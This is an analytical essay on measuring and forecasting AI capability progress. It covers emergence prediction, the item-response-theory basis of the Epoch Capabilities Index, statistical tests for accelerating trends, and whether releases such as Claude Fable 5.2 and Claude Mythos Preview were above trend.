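It is easier to predict a score that has already begun to rise. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters. They fitted a simple curve relating benchmark accuracy to training computation, and used it to predict the accuracy of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much computation. The average error on twelve benchmarks was two percentage points. But they left out runs that scored less than five points above chance, so their method can't predict when a flat score will start to rise.

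Snell and colleagues tried to predict when an ability takes off. They gave weak models extra training on the task, which made the ability appear earlier, and measured how the take-off point moved as they reduced that training. By extrapolating to almost no extra training, they could in some cases predict the take-off point for models trained with four times as much computation.

van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, got much further by making the test easier. They gave models varying amounts of help with each problem, for instance by showing them part of a worked solution. Even weak models then scored above zero, and a small increase in help had much the same effect as a small increase in scale. The researchers fitted one curve to both and read off its prediction for no help at all.

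Their best example is the Delphi family of models, tested on school mathematics problems. Without help, every model trained with less than 10²² FLOPs scored 2% or less, and the one trained with 10²³ scored 25.9%. The method predicted that score to within three points using only models trained with up to 10²⁰ FLOPs, a thousandth of the computation. An ordinary extrapolation from the same models was 13 points too low. Over all the model families and benchmarks, the method's median error was 4.3 points, compared with 21 for ordinary extrapolation.

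This is a jump by the 2022 definition, yet it could be predicted from small models. The method needs problems with worked solutions, and for Delphi it also needed several training runs at most model sizes. With the original single runs, the average error across the Delphi forecasts was 10.2 points instead of 3.3.

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, predicted when a transition would occur within individual training runs. The models were tiny, with two layers, and were trained on an artificial language. The ability was again copying from earlier text. An internal component that attends to the previous token formed about 975 steps before the ability appeared, a lead of typically about 15% of the run. Howe fixed the forecasting rule before training new models, and the ability appeared within the predicted 300-step window in 10 of 10 runs with a changed design and 9 of 10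 with a new language.

Howe also looked for a case where the rule fails, and found one. In a language where the early component was useful on its own, the component formed in all ten runs that could never acquire the ability, so the rule gave ten false alarms. A rule that combined the component with a second signal gave none. Such warnings seem to depend on knowing how the ability works inside the model, which researchers don't know for most of the abilities that people worry about.

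The order in which models learn skills may be easier to predict than the timing. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) compared that order across 36 pairs of models. With a fixed pass mark for every model, the average rank correlation was 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement. When the pass mark was half of each model's best score, the correlation fell to 0.53, so even the order depends partly on the scoring rule.

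### From a model family to the frontier

The experiments hold the method fixed and vary the scale, whereas developers change both from one release to the next, and a better method can move the threshold. Wei and colleagues found 14 tasks on which a 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM beat chance while GPT-3 and LaMDA, both more than twice as large, did not. A scaling curve for GPT-3 would not have helped predict that result. They suggested better training data and differences in architecture as possible reasons for PaLM's advantage.

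The experiments are also small. The largest Delphi model used 10²³ FLOPs, about 4% of the compute Google had used to train the largest PaLM model by 2022. Training a frontier model dozens of times with different random seeds is too expensive, so it is hard to tell how much luck contributes to any one release.

The scoring problem carries over best, because $p^{30}$ behaves the same way whether $p$ rises through scale or a new method. If a new model jumps ahead on a pass-or-fail benchmark, one can rescore its answers with partial credit to see whether the jump remains. Combining many benchmarks may smooth out individual thresholds, but it requires putting their scores on one scale.

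A developer can check more directly by training smaller models with the new recipe. OpenAI did something like this for GPT-4, according to Krajewski and colleagues, predicting the model's results on a set of programming problems from runs that used a thousandth of the computation. If a new model fits the curve from its own smaller versions, its developer had good reason to expect the result, even if it is far above the public trend. Outsiders usually can't make this check because they see only the finished model.

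## Putting many benchmarks on one scale

Most benchmarks are useful only for a short time. As Epoch AI points out, a benchmark can separate models only while their scores are somewhere in the middle. Differences in ability don't show up when the models all score about 0% or about 100%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of both cases. OpenAI's GPT-1 and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, although GPT-2 was substantially better. OpenAI's o1 and o3 would both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, a 2019 test of common sense in which the model works out what an ambiguous word refers to.

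According to Epoch AI, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, as the best models get close to full marks. Researchers then switch to harder tests. Measuring whether progress sped up between 2022 and 2026 therefore requires comparing models that were mostly tested on different benchmarks.

### Joining the tests

Schools have a similar problem when they compare pupils who sat different exams. Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, deals with this by estimating test difficulty and pupil ability together, on one scale. Similarly, chess puzzles can have ratings, just as players do, and a player should solve a puzzle with the same rating about half the time.

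Suppose model A was tested only on an old benchmark and scored 27%, while model C was tested only on a new one and scored 73%. Comparing them requires a model B that was tested on both. Say B scored 73% on the old benchmark and 12% on the new one. On the standard S-shaped curve, a score of 73% puts a model one unit above a benchmark's difficulty, 27% puts it one unit below, and 12% puts it two units below. B is therefore one unit above the old benchmark and two units below the new one, so the new benchmark is three units harder. A is one unit below the old benchmark and C is one unit above the new one, so C is five units (1 + 3 + 1) more capable than A.

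The answer depends heavily on B's scores. If B had scored 18% on the new exam instead of 12%, the new exam would be only 2.5 units harder, and C would be 4.5 units ahead of A. Every other model known only from the new exam would also lose half a unit relative to A. An error in the link between two tests therefore has little effect on comparisons between models of the same period, but it can distort a trend that runs over several years. Having many models take both tests reduces this error.

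The example also assumed that scores on both exams rise equally fast with capability. Real benchmarks differ in this, so the Epoch Capabilities Index gives each benchmark a slope as well as a difficulty:

$$\text{expected score} = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

Here $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$ (its ECI score), $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $\alpha_b$ is the benchmark's slope. The function $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. If a model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, its expected score is 50%.

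To show what the slope does, Epoch AI compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, with ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles. Both benchmarks have a difficulty of 145.4.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

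The last row is $2\ln 4$, or about 2.77, divided by the slope. At 14 ECI points a year, the frontier would cross this range in about eleven months on ARC-AGI and two and a half years on WeirdML. ARC-AGI is better at separating models of nearly equal capability, but it becomes useless sooner.

Under this formula, steady progress can also look uneven on a single benchmark. If the frontier started 14 points below ARC-AGI's difficulty and rose by exactly seven points every six months, the best score would go from 5% to 19%, 50%, 81% and 95%. The six-month gains would be 14, 31, 31 and 14 percentage points, which looks like an acceleration followed by a slowdown.

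### What goes into the index

Ho and colleagues fitted this model to 1,324 scores from 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks, fewer than one in five of the 6,802 scores there would be if every model had taken every benchmark. They left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer. Epoch AI now requires each model to have at least four scores between 10% and 90%, because it is hard to judge a model's capability from a score near either end. When it launched the ECI, Epoch explained that it keeps old, saturated tests such as WinoGrande in the index so that the scale reaches back to earlier models.

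The newest benchmarks have the opposite problem. When nearly every model scores close to zero on a test, the scores give little information about how difficult it is. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of such tests.

In education, the "items" of item response theory are individual questions. Ho and colleagues had to treat each benchmark as one item, because for many benchmarks only the overall score is available. As a result, splitting a benchmark into two similar halves and entering both would make it count about twice as much, even though no model had answered any new questions.

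### Zero, unit and uncertainty

The formula doesn't determine where the scale starts or how large a point is. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all expected scores the same, because only the difference between capability and difficulty matters. So does doubling them all and halving every slope. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The published index instead sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150 and places every other model relative to them, so a model halfway between the two gets 140.

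The choice of anchors is arbitrary, but it doesn't affect the measurement of jumps. If new data widened the estimated gap between the anchors by 5% and changed nothing else, Claude Fable 5.2 would drop from 174 to about 172. Its lead over the trend and the trend's yearly gain would shrink by the same proportion, so the model would still be the same number of months ahead.

Until November 2026, Epoch AI looked for the single set of capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fitted the scores. Emilia Álvarez and Alexander Barry then moved the index to Bayesian estimation. Bogaart and colleagues explain that this gives better-justified ranges and allows direct comparisons between models. The new method draws thousands of complete sets of values, with better-fitting values appearing more often, and Epoch AI normally uses 4,000 of these sets. A model's published score is its average over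 them, and its 90% interval leaves out the lowest and highest 5%. The two anchors have no interval because they stay at 130 and 150 in every draw.

The probability that one model is more capable than another is the share of draws in which it scores higher. If model A scores higher than model B in 3,600 of 4,000 draws, the probability is 90%. The two published intervals aren't enough to calculate this, because the models' scores can share errors. Suppose A and B were given the same tests and A did slightly better on all of them. If those tests are harder than Epoch AI estimates, both scores should be higher, but A is still ahead. Their intervals could overlap almost completely even though A scores higher in nearly every draw.

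These probabilities assume that the statistical model is right, including some technical choices that can affect the result. The distribution that Epoch AI uses for random variation in scores doesn't allow a score of exactly 100%, so Epoch AI enters 99.9% instead. In *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, Tim H (2026) objects to the influence of this step. The choice of 99.9% may matter because, under the formula, a model's expected score on ARC-AGI reaches 99% when the model is 22 points above the benchmark's difficulty, but doesn't reach 99.9% until it is 33 points above.

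### The objection to equal intervals

Epoch AI says that, at least in theory, equal gains on the ECI represent equal amounts of improvement, so a rise from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. Epoch therefore interprets a steeper rise in the index over time as faster progress, though it warns that other things people care about may not rise in proportion to the index.

Some critics argue that no current measure of AI capability has meaningful intervals. They accept that benchmarks can show which of two models is better, but they think the size of the measured gap comes mostly from the analyst's assumptions.

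One of these assumptions is the logistic curve, which makes a rise from 50% to 73% on a benchmark worth about as much as a rise from 88% to 95%. With the cumulative normal curve, another standard choice in test theory, the second rise is worth about four-fifths as much as the first. Both curves put the models in the same order on that benchmark.

One could go further and stretch the capability scale in any way that keeps models in the same order, then redraw each benchmark's curve to match. The predicted scores would be exactly the same. Requiring all benchmarks to have the same S shape and differ only in difficulty and slope rules this out. That requirement is convenient, but there is no strong reason to think it is true. For instance, on a test with equal numbers of very easy and very hard questions, scores would rise quickly to 50%, stay there over a wide range of capability, and then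 rise again.

The critics' larger worry is that if benchmarks shift towards the strengths of the latest models, the index can rise faster without any acceleration in general ability. People design tests to separate the models they have now or expect soon. Many of the newer tests cover mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, the same skills that developers have trained reasoning models in. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their own collection of benchmarks probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning.

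The slopes can cause a related problem. When a benchmark has few results, Epoch AI's Bayesian method pulls its estimated slope towards a typical value. If new benchmarks are steeper than that, the method will attribute too much of the difference in scores to the models and overstate the gaps between them.

Time horizons may not provide an independent check on the ECI, even though hours have a real zero and a real unit, because the two may be the same measure on different scales. Five ECI points correspond roughly to one doubling of the time horizon, so a steady gain of 14 points a year is about 2.8 doublings, or a sevenfold increase. The same progress is a straight line on a chart of ECI scores and an exponential curve on a chart of hours, and neither chart can show which scale measures capability.

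Taking hours literally also has strange results. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of less than five hours, and Claude Opus 4.6's was about seven hours longer. In hours, that step was a bigger advance than all the progress that led up to Opus 4.5, although it was 1.3 doublings and many doublings came before it. Few people would rank it above decades of AI research, which is a reason to prefer doublings. But this is a judgement about what "capability" should mean, which no measurement can settle.

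### What supports the scale

The scale does at least predict other measures of capability. Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line between their capability estimates and the logarithm of METR's time horizons, using about 60% of the models that had both. In the remaining models, the estimates accounted for 85% of the variation ($R^2 = 0.85$). Individual benchmarks did less well, with a median of 62% across the 18 that had enough data for the same test. The capability estimates also predicted individual benchmark scores fairly well, with an average $R^2$ of 0.81 on benchmarks with more than 40 results. There were exceptions. For example, Claude models did better than predicted at programming and worse on a test involving images. An index with several axes can represent such differences.

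These results are good evidence that one number captures much of what benchmarks measure. They are weaker evidence that the scale has equal intervals, because both measures come from test scores and could share a distortion. METR's tasks also range from very short software actions to long projects, so the kind of task may change along with the difficulty there as well.

Frontier capability rose roughly in a straight line over time, even though Ho and colleagues gave their model no release dates or information about computing power. This also supports the scale, because an arbitrarily warped one would probably not have produced such a simple pattern. But people keep writing harder tests as language models improve, which might itself help to produce a regular rise. If the scale had straightened the trend, the straight line would also be a poor argument against acceleration.

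The scale could depend on which models are in the data. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) applied item response theory to the individual questions in several mathematics and programming benchmarks, using 12 models. The researchers then dropped each model in turn and estimated the difficulties again. On every benchmark, the new estimates had an average correlation of at least 0.97 with the old ones. The scale therefore doesn't seem to depend on any one model, at least for questions like these. But every refit used the same kind of curve, so the test doesn't show that the curve is right.

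### Claims that need only order

Many claims about AI progress don't require a scale with equal intervals. The table below contains invented scores for two developers, A and B. The two rescaled columns stretch or compress parts of the scale but keep the scores in the same order.

| Month | Model | Original score | Rescaling 1 | Rescaling 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 6 | A2 | 110 | 120 | 120 |
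| 10 | B1 | 110 | 120 | 120 |
| 12 | A3 | 120 | 140 | 140 |
| 16 | B2 | 120 | 140 | 140 |
| 18 | A4 | 140 | 160 | 150 |

In all three columns, A4 is the best model, A has led throughout, and B took four months to match each of A2 and A3. B's lag is the same on every scale because it depends only on the dates when each developer first reached a given level, and relabeling that level from 120 to 140 doesn't change those dates.

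The same six releases can look like an acceleration, steady progress or a slowdown, depending on which column's scale is used. On the original scale, A had been gaining ten points every six months and then gained 20 with A4, which puts A4 six months ahead of trend. Under the first rescaling, A gained 20 points every time, so A4 is on trend. Under the second, A4 gained ten points where the trend would have given 20, which puts it three months behind.

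We only need the models' ranking and release dates to tell who holds the record, how often it changes hands and how long rivals take to catch up. The same information lets us count the months between a model's release and the date a forecaster predicted for its score. To measure how far a model is from an extrapolated trend, we need either a scale with meaningful intervals or an assumed curve. The same is true for claims that progress has accelerated or that one release was a bigger step than another.

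Some measures of lag depend on the intervals between scores. If an analyst averages the lag over every tenth point on the index, stretching part of the scale gives that part more weight. The intervals also matter when an analyst draws a line between a developer's releases to estimate when it would have reached a level it skipped. Gaps stated in points depend on them too. If A4 is 20 points ahead of B2 on one scale and ten on another, a claim such as "twice as far behind as last year" may be true on only one of them.

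Even the order of the models depends partly on assumptions. If two models were tested on the same benchmarks and one scored higher on all of them, any reasonable scale will rank it higher. But if they were tested on different benchmarks, or each scored higher on some, their order depends on how the statistical model estimates difficulty and weighs the results. Fitting a different curve to the original data could reverse that order, though rescaling the finished scores can't. This matters mainly for models with similar scores.

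### How much distortion it would take

A rescaling can remove a jump, but a plausible rescaling may not. In the invented example, the first rescaling makes points above 120, exactly the old record, worth half as much as points below it. Explaining away a real acceleration this way requires a distortion of the right size in the right place.

We can calculate how distorted the scale would have to be to explain these results. To cancel the difference between Epoch AI's rates of 14 and 6 points a year, a point gained by reasoning models would have to be worth only 43% as much as a point gained by other models. For Claude Fable 5.2, the trend predicted a gain of 2.6 points in the 2.2 months since the last record, and the model gained five. Its lead over the trend disappears if a point above 169 is worth about half as much as a point below. Replacing the logistic curve with the normal one probably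 wouldn't make that much difference, since the two differ by only about a fifth in the range considered earlier. A change in what the benchmarks test might be enough. The benchmark slopes of WeirdML and ARC-AGI differ by a factor of 2.6, so large errors in the slopes could distort the scale enough.

Where the scale is distorted matters because a gradual distortion can't remove a sharp bend. Suppose progress switches from a rate of $b$ to a rate of $b'$ when the frontier stands at $S_0$, and let $f$ be a smooth rescaling. The rescaled frontier rises at $f'(S_0)\,b$ just before the switch and at $f'(S_0)\,b'$ just after it, so the ratio of the two rates is still $b'/b$. To change that ratio, the scale itself would need a bend at $S_0$. The critics point to a possible bend in the scale in 2024, when reasoning models and new reasoning benchmarks arrived at about the same time. Refitting the index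 on benchmarks that already existed by then could test this explanation, provided that enough of them were still hard enough to separate the later models.

Because so few models set records, a sharp bend and a gentle curve can look alike. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reanalyses METR's task results with a Bayesian item response model and finds that four shapes of growth fit equally well but give different forecasts. The 95% interval for when models will reach a time horizon of 125 years runs from June 2031 to October 2033 if time horizons keep doubling at a constant rate. If the doublings speed up along a quadratic curve, it runs from July 2028 to March 2032.

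Ho and colleagues tested their method for detecting accelerations on simulated data with a known rate of progress. The method fitted two straight lines to the frontier, chose the date where they met, and raised an alarm if the second was sufficiently steeper than the first. With moderate noise, it detected a doubling of the rate within two to three months if the acceleration affected all models. But in simulations without an acceleration, it raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. They recommend treating an alarm as a reason to look for other evidence.

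## Testing the public record for jumps and changes of slope

To test for an acceleration, an analyst fits several curves to a list of release dates and scores, then checks which one fits best, or which would have predicted the later scores from the earlier ones. The test can find only the kinds of change that the chosen curves allow.

| Curve | Formula | Can show a level jump? | Can show a change of slope? |
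|---|---|---|---|
| One straight line | $a + bt$ | No | No |
| Two lines that meet at date $\tau$ | $a + bt + c\max(0,\, t-\tau)$ | No | Yes, from $b$ to $b+c$ |
| Separate lines for two kinds of model | $a_1 + b_1t$ and $a_2 + b_2t$ | Yes | Yes |
| A smoothly accelerating curve, such as a quadratic | $a + bt + ct^2$ | No | Yes, a little every day |

With separate lines, the level jump on any date $t_0$ is the gap between them, $(a_2 - a_1) + (b_2 - b_1)t_0$.

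If a formula has no term for a level jump, fitting it to data that contain one will distort its other estimates, such as the slope. Suppose a score rises steadily by six points a year for four years and also jumps once, by five points, at the midpoint. A straight line fitted to those four years has a slope of nearly eight points a year rather than six.

### A break in April 2024

In December 2025, Epoch AI took a set of 149 models released over four years and kept the 17 that had set a record on the ECI. It fitted two lines to their scores, requiring the lines to meet at a break. It tried 5,000 possible dates for the break, found the best pair of lines for each, and chose the date with the smallest squared error, 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year afterwards.

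Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the comparison needs a penalty for the extra fitted numbers. Epoch AI used two standard criteria that include such a penalty, the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria (AIC and BIC), for which lower is better. With 17 records, AIC adds 2 for each fitted number and BIC adds about 2.8. A single line has two fitted numbers, and the broken line has four: a starting level, two slopes and the date of the break. The break reduced the squared error by about 40%, enough to outweigh the added penalty under both criteria. AIC fell from 48.8 to 43.6 and BIC from 50.4 to 47.0.

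This is decent evidence that progress sped up, but AIC and BIC both count the break date as one ordinary fitted parameter. Searching 5,000 dates gives more chances to find a break in random scatter than that allows for. Epoch AI also drew 2,000 random samples from its data. The broken line had the better AIC in 90% of them and the better BIC in about 80%, and the estimated speed-up ranged from 1.3 to 3.1 times. Epoch AI didn't test a smoothly accelerating curve, so the study can't show that anything in particular happened in April 2024.

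The estimated date is also a little odd. Its 90% interval runs from March 2023 to 19 August 2024. Taken literally, that puts the speed-up before OpenAI's first reasoning models, which came out on 12 September 2024.

### Eight curves and a test on later data

The April 2026 study by Epoch AI compared more curves and judged them by how accurate their predictions were. It included a single line, separate lines for reasoning and other models, a line with an optional break, and five accelerating curves, which ranged from one only slightly steeper than a straight line to a hyperbola.

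The method is called expanding-window cross-validation. For the ECI, the first window ended in June 2024. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the data in the window, measured its error in predicting scores over the next six months, then added one observation to the window and repeated the process. It chose the six-month horizon in advance, so it couldn't pick one that favoured a particular curve.

One round of the test uses the twelve models that set ECI records from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-5 Pro in October 2025 to predict the four records of the following six months. A straight line through all twelve has a root-mean-square error of 2.4 points, compared with 1.1 points for a line through only the seven reasoning models. The separate line for reasoning models is more accurate in this round, but the average over many such rounds decides the overall result.

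Separate lines, with a one-off jump followed by a trend two to three times as steep, did best on the ECI, METR's time horizons and the mathematics index. But several accelerating curves with no jump did about as well when Epoch AI repeated the comparison after dropping single observations or blocks of data. The study therefore gives strong evidence that progress accelerated, but much weaker evidence about the shape of the acceleration.

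Cross-validation also can't remove all the hindsight. Epoch AI tested a separate line for reasoning models because it already knew that they had become important. In June 2024 nobody could have drawn that line, because no developer had released a reasoning model.

On the fourth measure, built from the machine-learning problems in WeirdML, the single line predicted best. The first window for WeirdML ended in January 2025, four months after the first reasoning models appeared, so every prediction was for the period after their release. The test therefore had little chance of detecting a break in September 2024.

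### The size of the jump

Epoch AI later updated the two ECI trends using data from 1 September 2026. It fitted one line to ten non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, and another to thirteen reasoning models, from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5. Each model had been the best of its kind when it came out. The slope was about 6 points a year for the non-reasoning models and about 14 for the reasoning models.

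On 12 September 2024, the reasoning line is at 137.3 and the other line is at 132.6. This jump of 4.7 points equals about nine months of progress at the old rate. By November 2026, the gap between the lines is more than 21 points. If the slopes are right, the jump accounts for only about a fifth of that gap and the change of slope accounts for the rest.

Developers were still releasing models both with and without reasoning training that winter, so we can compare them directly without fitting a line. In December 2024, o1 scored 142.7 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, released six days earlier, scored 135.2. DeepSeek's models allow a closer comparison, because DeepSeek made R1 by adding reasoning training to its V3 base model. R1 came out less than four weeks after V3 and scored 6.6 points more, a gain that would have taken a year at the old rate. But the "thinking" version of Gemini 2.0 Flash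 that Google released in January 2025 scored only one point more than the ordinary version from the month before.

These gaps are hard to explain with a smooth curve, which gives only one expected score for each date. They are evidence of a real jump in level, at least for some developers.

The jump may also explain the odd April date in the December study. The two lines, extended backwards, cross in early February 2024, seven months before the first reasoning model. A method that forces its lines to meet tends to put the break near that crossing, even if the real change came later and began with a jump. The April date is therefore compatible with a change in September.

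The term "reasoning" covers two changes that developers made at about the same time, using more computation for each answer and more reinforcement learning in training. Epoch AI also counted every model released after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, so from March 2025 onwards its label depends only on release date.

### Why the studies give different rates

The later rate is 15.5 points a year in the December study and 14 in the September data, and the difference is largely due to how each treats the jump. The December study's second line starts in April 2024, before o1-mini and o1 arrived, so its slope includes some of the jump. The reasoning line in the September data starts at o1-mini, so the jump raises its height instead of its slope. The September data also include seven more months of records.

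The earlier rates, 8.3 and 6, differ mainly because the series start at different times. The December data go back to DeepMind's Gopher, which scored 104 in December 2021. GPT-4 reached 126 in March 2023, so the record rose by about 17 points a year over that period, faster than after the supposed acceleration. It then rose by less than two points in thirteen months. GPT-4 held the record for roughly a year, and according to Epoch AI the next-longest holder, o1, kept it for a little over three months.

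So one could describe 2024 as the end of a quiet year instead of the start of unusually fast progress. The early scores are too uncertain to show which description is right. Gopher's 90% interval runs from 82 to 110, and Epoch AI says its conclusions hold without the pre-2023 models. But a series that starts with GPT-4 begins just after a jump, with the flat stretch immediately following.

The estimated speed-up at the arrival of reasoning models depends heavily on GPT-4. Removing GPT-4 from the ten non-reasoning models and refitting the line raises their rate from 6.4 to 10.8 points a year, which shrinks the speed-up from a factor of 2.2 to 1.3. The level jump barely changes, from 4.7 points to 4.9.

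GPT-4 was obviously a frontier model, so there is no good reason to leave it out. Adding GPT-3.5, from March 2022, would bring the rate back to about six. But one model out of ten can account for most of the change of slope, so that change is less well supported than the jump. The April study's similar results for time horizons and mathematics give it some further support.

### Which releases count

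A record series includes only models that set a new high score, and this affects both its level and its slope. Five of the thirteen reasoning records belong to OpenAI's "pro" versions, which use more computation on each answer. Their advantage over the ordinary versions grew from less than half a point for o3-pro and GPT-5 Pro in 2025 to three points for GPT-5.5 Pro. Part of the apparent progress therefore came from a larger inference budget. That part is small, because the slope only falls from 14.2 to 13.2 points a year when the pro versions are removed and the next-best models set the records.

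Epoch AI's April study also tried a series of all mainline releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set records. Such a series includes disappointing flagships, but a developer catching up with the record can look like acceleration. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 came out ten weeks after Opus 4.5 and scored five points more, a rate of 25 points a year. Over almost the same period, the record rose at 15 points a year.

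The record score can rise when more developers reach the frontier, even if their models are no better than the previous leader's. Suppose five developers have equally capable models, and each measured score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of two points. The highest of the five scores will be 2.3 points too high on average, whereas a lone developer's score would be right on average. The real effect is smaller because many of the errors in ECI scores are shared, but it will still raise the record somewhat.

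Release frequency also affects how much weight each period gets. An ordinary fit counts every record once, so the year after GPT-4 contributes hardly any points, while a spring with frequent releases contributes several. Using a value for every day instead gives each month roughly equal weight. The April study did this in two ways, by carrying each record forward until the next and by drawing straight lines between records, and its main conclusions held in both.

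Drawing lines between records to get daily values turns fewer than twenty records into hundreds of data points without adding information, so a standard significance test would make results look far more certain than they are. When Epoch AI checked which curves were best, it partly dealt with this by dropping whole blocks of days at a time. Each line also requires knowing the next record, so the daily values can't show how progress looked at the time.

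### Is Claude Fable 5.2 a jump?

Epoch AI's September update gave a 90% prediction interval for the next record for each week until January 2027. Claude Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November and scored 174, compared with an interval of about 164.4 to 173.9 for that date. This is a fairer test than most because the interval was based on data from before the model existed.

But the score is so close to the edge of the range that small revisions matter. Epoch AI's model pages, including *GPT-5.2* (2026), later showed a best score of 173, which is inside the range. The range also comes from the old scoring method. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 now score about two points higher than in the September data, although Gemini 3 Pro's score hasn't changed. If the whole trend shifted up by one point, Fable 5.2 at 173 would be about four points above it instead of six, or three and a half months ahead instead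 of five.

One model in twenty should land above such a range even if nothing has changed, and people pay attention to the ones that do. Bogaart and colleagues called the score "just one data point". A few months earlier, the same method would have suggested a slowdown, because OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, both released in July 2026, each scored two points below the trend for records.

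There had already been one false alarm of this kind in the spring. After Claude Mythos Preview, Todd proposed checking whether the next one or two big releases were also above trend. The next two records, GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Fable 5, were 1.6 and 0.5 points above the September line, and July was weak, so this did not look like a new trend.

The jump at Fable 5.2 has more support. The record before it, GPT-6 Astra, was also above the line, by nearly four points on its revised score. Hong reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra then joined Fable 5.2 at the top of the ECI within about a week. An error in measuring a single model can't explain all three results, but they aren't independent, because frontier models take many of the same tests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, found that Fable 5.2 scored barely higher than Claude Opus 5.5 on some benchmarks and much higher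 on others, such as one of remote freelance work. The size of the jump therefore depends partly on which benchmarks are in the index.

The choice of curve makes an even bigger difference. A quadratic fitted only to the eighteen ECI records from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5 predicts 169.4 for early September and 173.5 for 9 November. GPT-6 Astra scored 169 and Fable 5.2 scored 174, so neither was a surprise on this curve. The quadratic fits the past worse than the separate lines do, typically missing by about two points instead of one, and it misses o1 by nearly four. But the April study couldn't rule out smooth acceleration, which would have predicted the autumn's two records.

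Later records would help separate the explanations, but there don't seem to be any yet. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) lists publications up to 3 December and includes no newer ECI record or new study of acceleration. On a different combined index, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) still placed Fable 5.2 first on 17 November, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra.

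The explanations make different predictions. The table shows roughly what each predicts for a record-setting model released on 9 May 2027, six months after Fable 5.2.

| Explanation | Expected ECI score |
|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 was a fluke, and the old line of 14 points a year still holds | 175 |
| Fable 5.2 was a one-off jump, and progress continues from 174 at the old rate | 181 |
| Progress has been accelerating smoothly since 2023, as in the quadratic | 185 |
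| A new trend began in June 2026 and continues at the pace from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2 | 188 |

For now, pure noise seems the least likely explanation, and some acceleration seems at least as likely as a one-off jump, because two records in a row were above the old line. A single release in May probably wouldn't settle which explanation is right, because Epoch AI's 90% range is about ten points wide, more than the gap between any two neighbouring rows. Several releases could, but Anthropic's pause may delay them.

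## One release examined: Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview is the 2026 release that people most often call a step change. Anthropic announced it on 7 April but considered it too dangerous for general release because of its hacking skills. It gave the model only to partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software. Anthropic also reported that the model was above its past trend in general capability. Several other groups then measured it, and their results range from exactly on trend to ten months ahead of it.

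### Anthropic's index and the slope ratio

Anthropic introduced its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), called AECI, in the model's system card (the technical report that accompanies a release). Anthropic uses the same statistical method as Epoch AI and includes Epoch AI's public scores, but it adds hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few models have scores on both the internal and the public benchmarks, so the link between the two sets is weak. Anthropic warns against comparing AECI scores with public ECI scores.

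To look for an acceleration, Anthropic takes its own record series, fits a line on each side of a chosen breakpoint and compares the slopes:

$$\text{slope ratio} = \frac{\text{points per year after the break}}{\text{points per year before the break}}$$

Anthropic tried three breakpoints and got ratios from 1.86 to about 4.3. The lowest and highest ratios came from placing the break at two consecutive models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6.

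| Breakpoint | Slope before | Slope after | Ratio | Time from break to Mythos Preview | Rise of the later line in that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 | 4.4 months | 10.6 points |
| Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 | 2.0 months | 11.3 points |

Both later lines rise by nearly the same amount, but the ratio more than doubles because the line from Opus 4.6 spans less than half as much time.

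A one-off jump alone can produce ratios like these. If the jump puts the newest model $m$ months ahead of trend, a line drawn to that model from the trend at a break $T$ months earlier has $1 + m/T$ times the trend's slope. For a model five months ahead, the ratio is 2.1 if the break is 4.4 months before the model and 3.5 if it is two months before. If Anthropic then stayed exactly five months ahead for another year, the ratio from the later break would fall to about 1.4.

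The number of months ahead of trend doesn't have this problem. Anthropic also fitted a single line to its eight frontier models up to Opus 4.6, with a slope of 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that line:

$$\frac{5.8}{13.6} \times 12 \approx 5.1 \text{ months ahead}$$

At the steeper rate of 15.7 points a year, the lead would be 4.4 months. Claude Opus 4.7 came out nine days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and was 1.0 point above the line, or less than a month ahead. Anthropic admitted that Opus 4.7 was the weaker model (Axios, *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos*, 2026).

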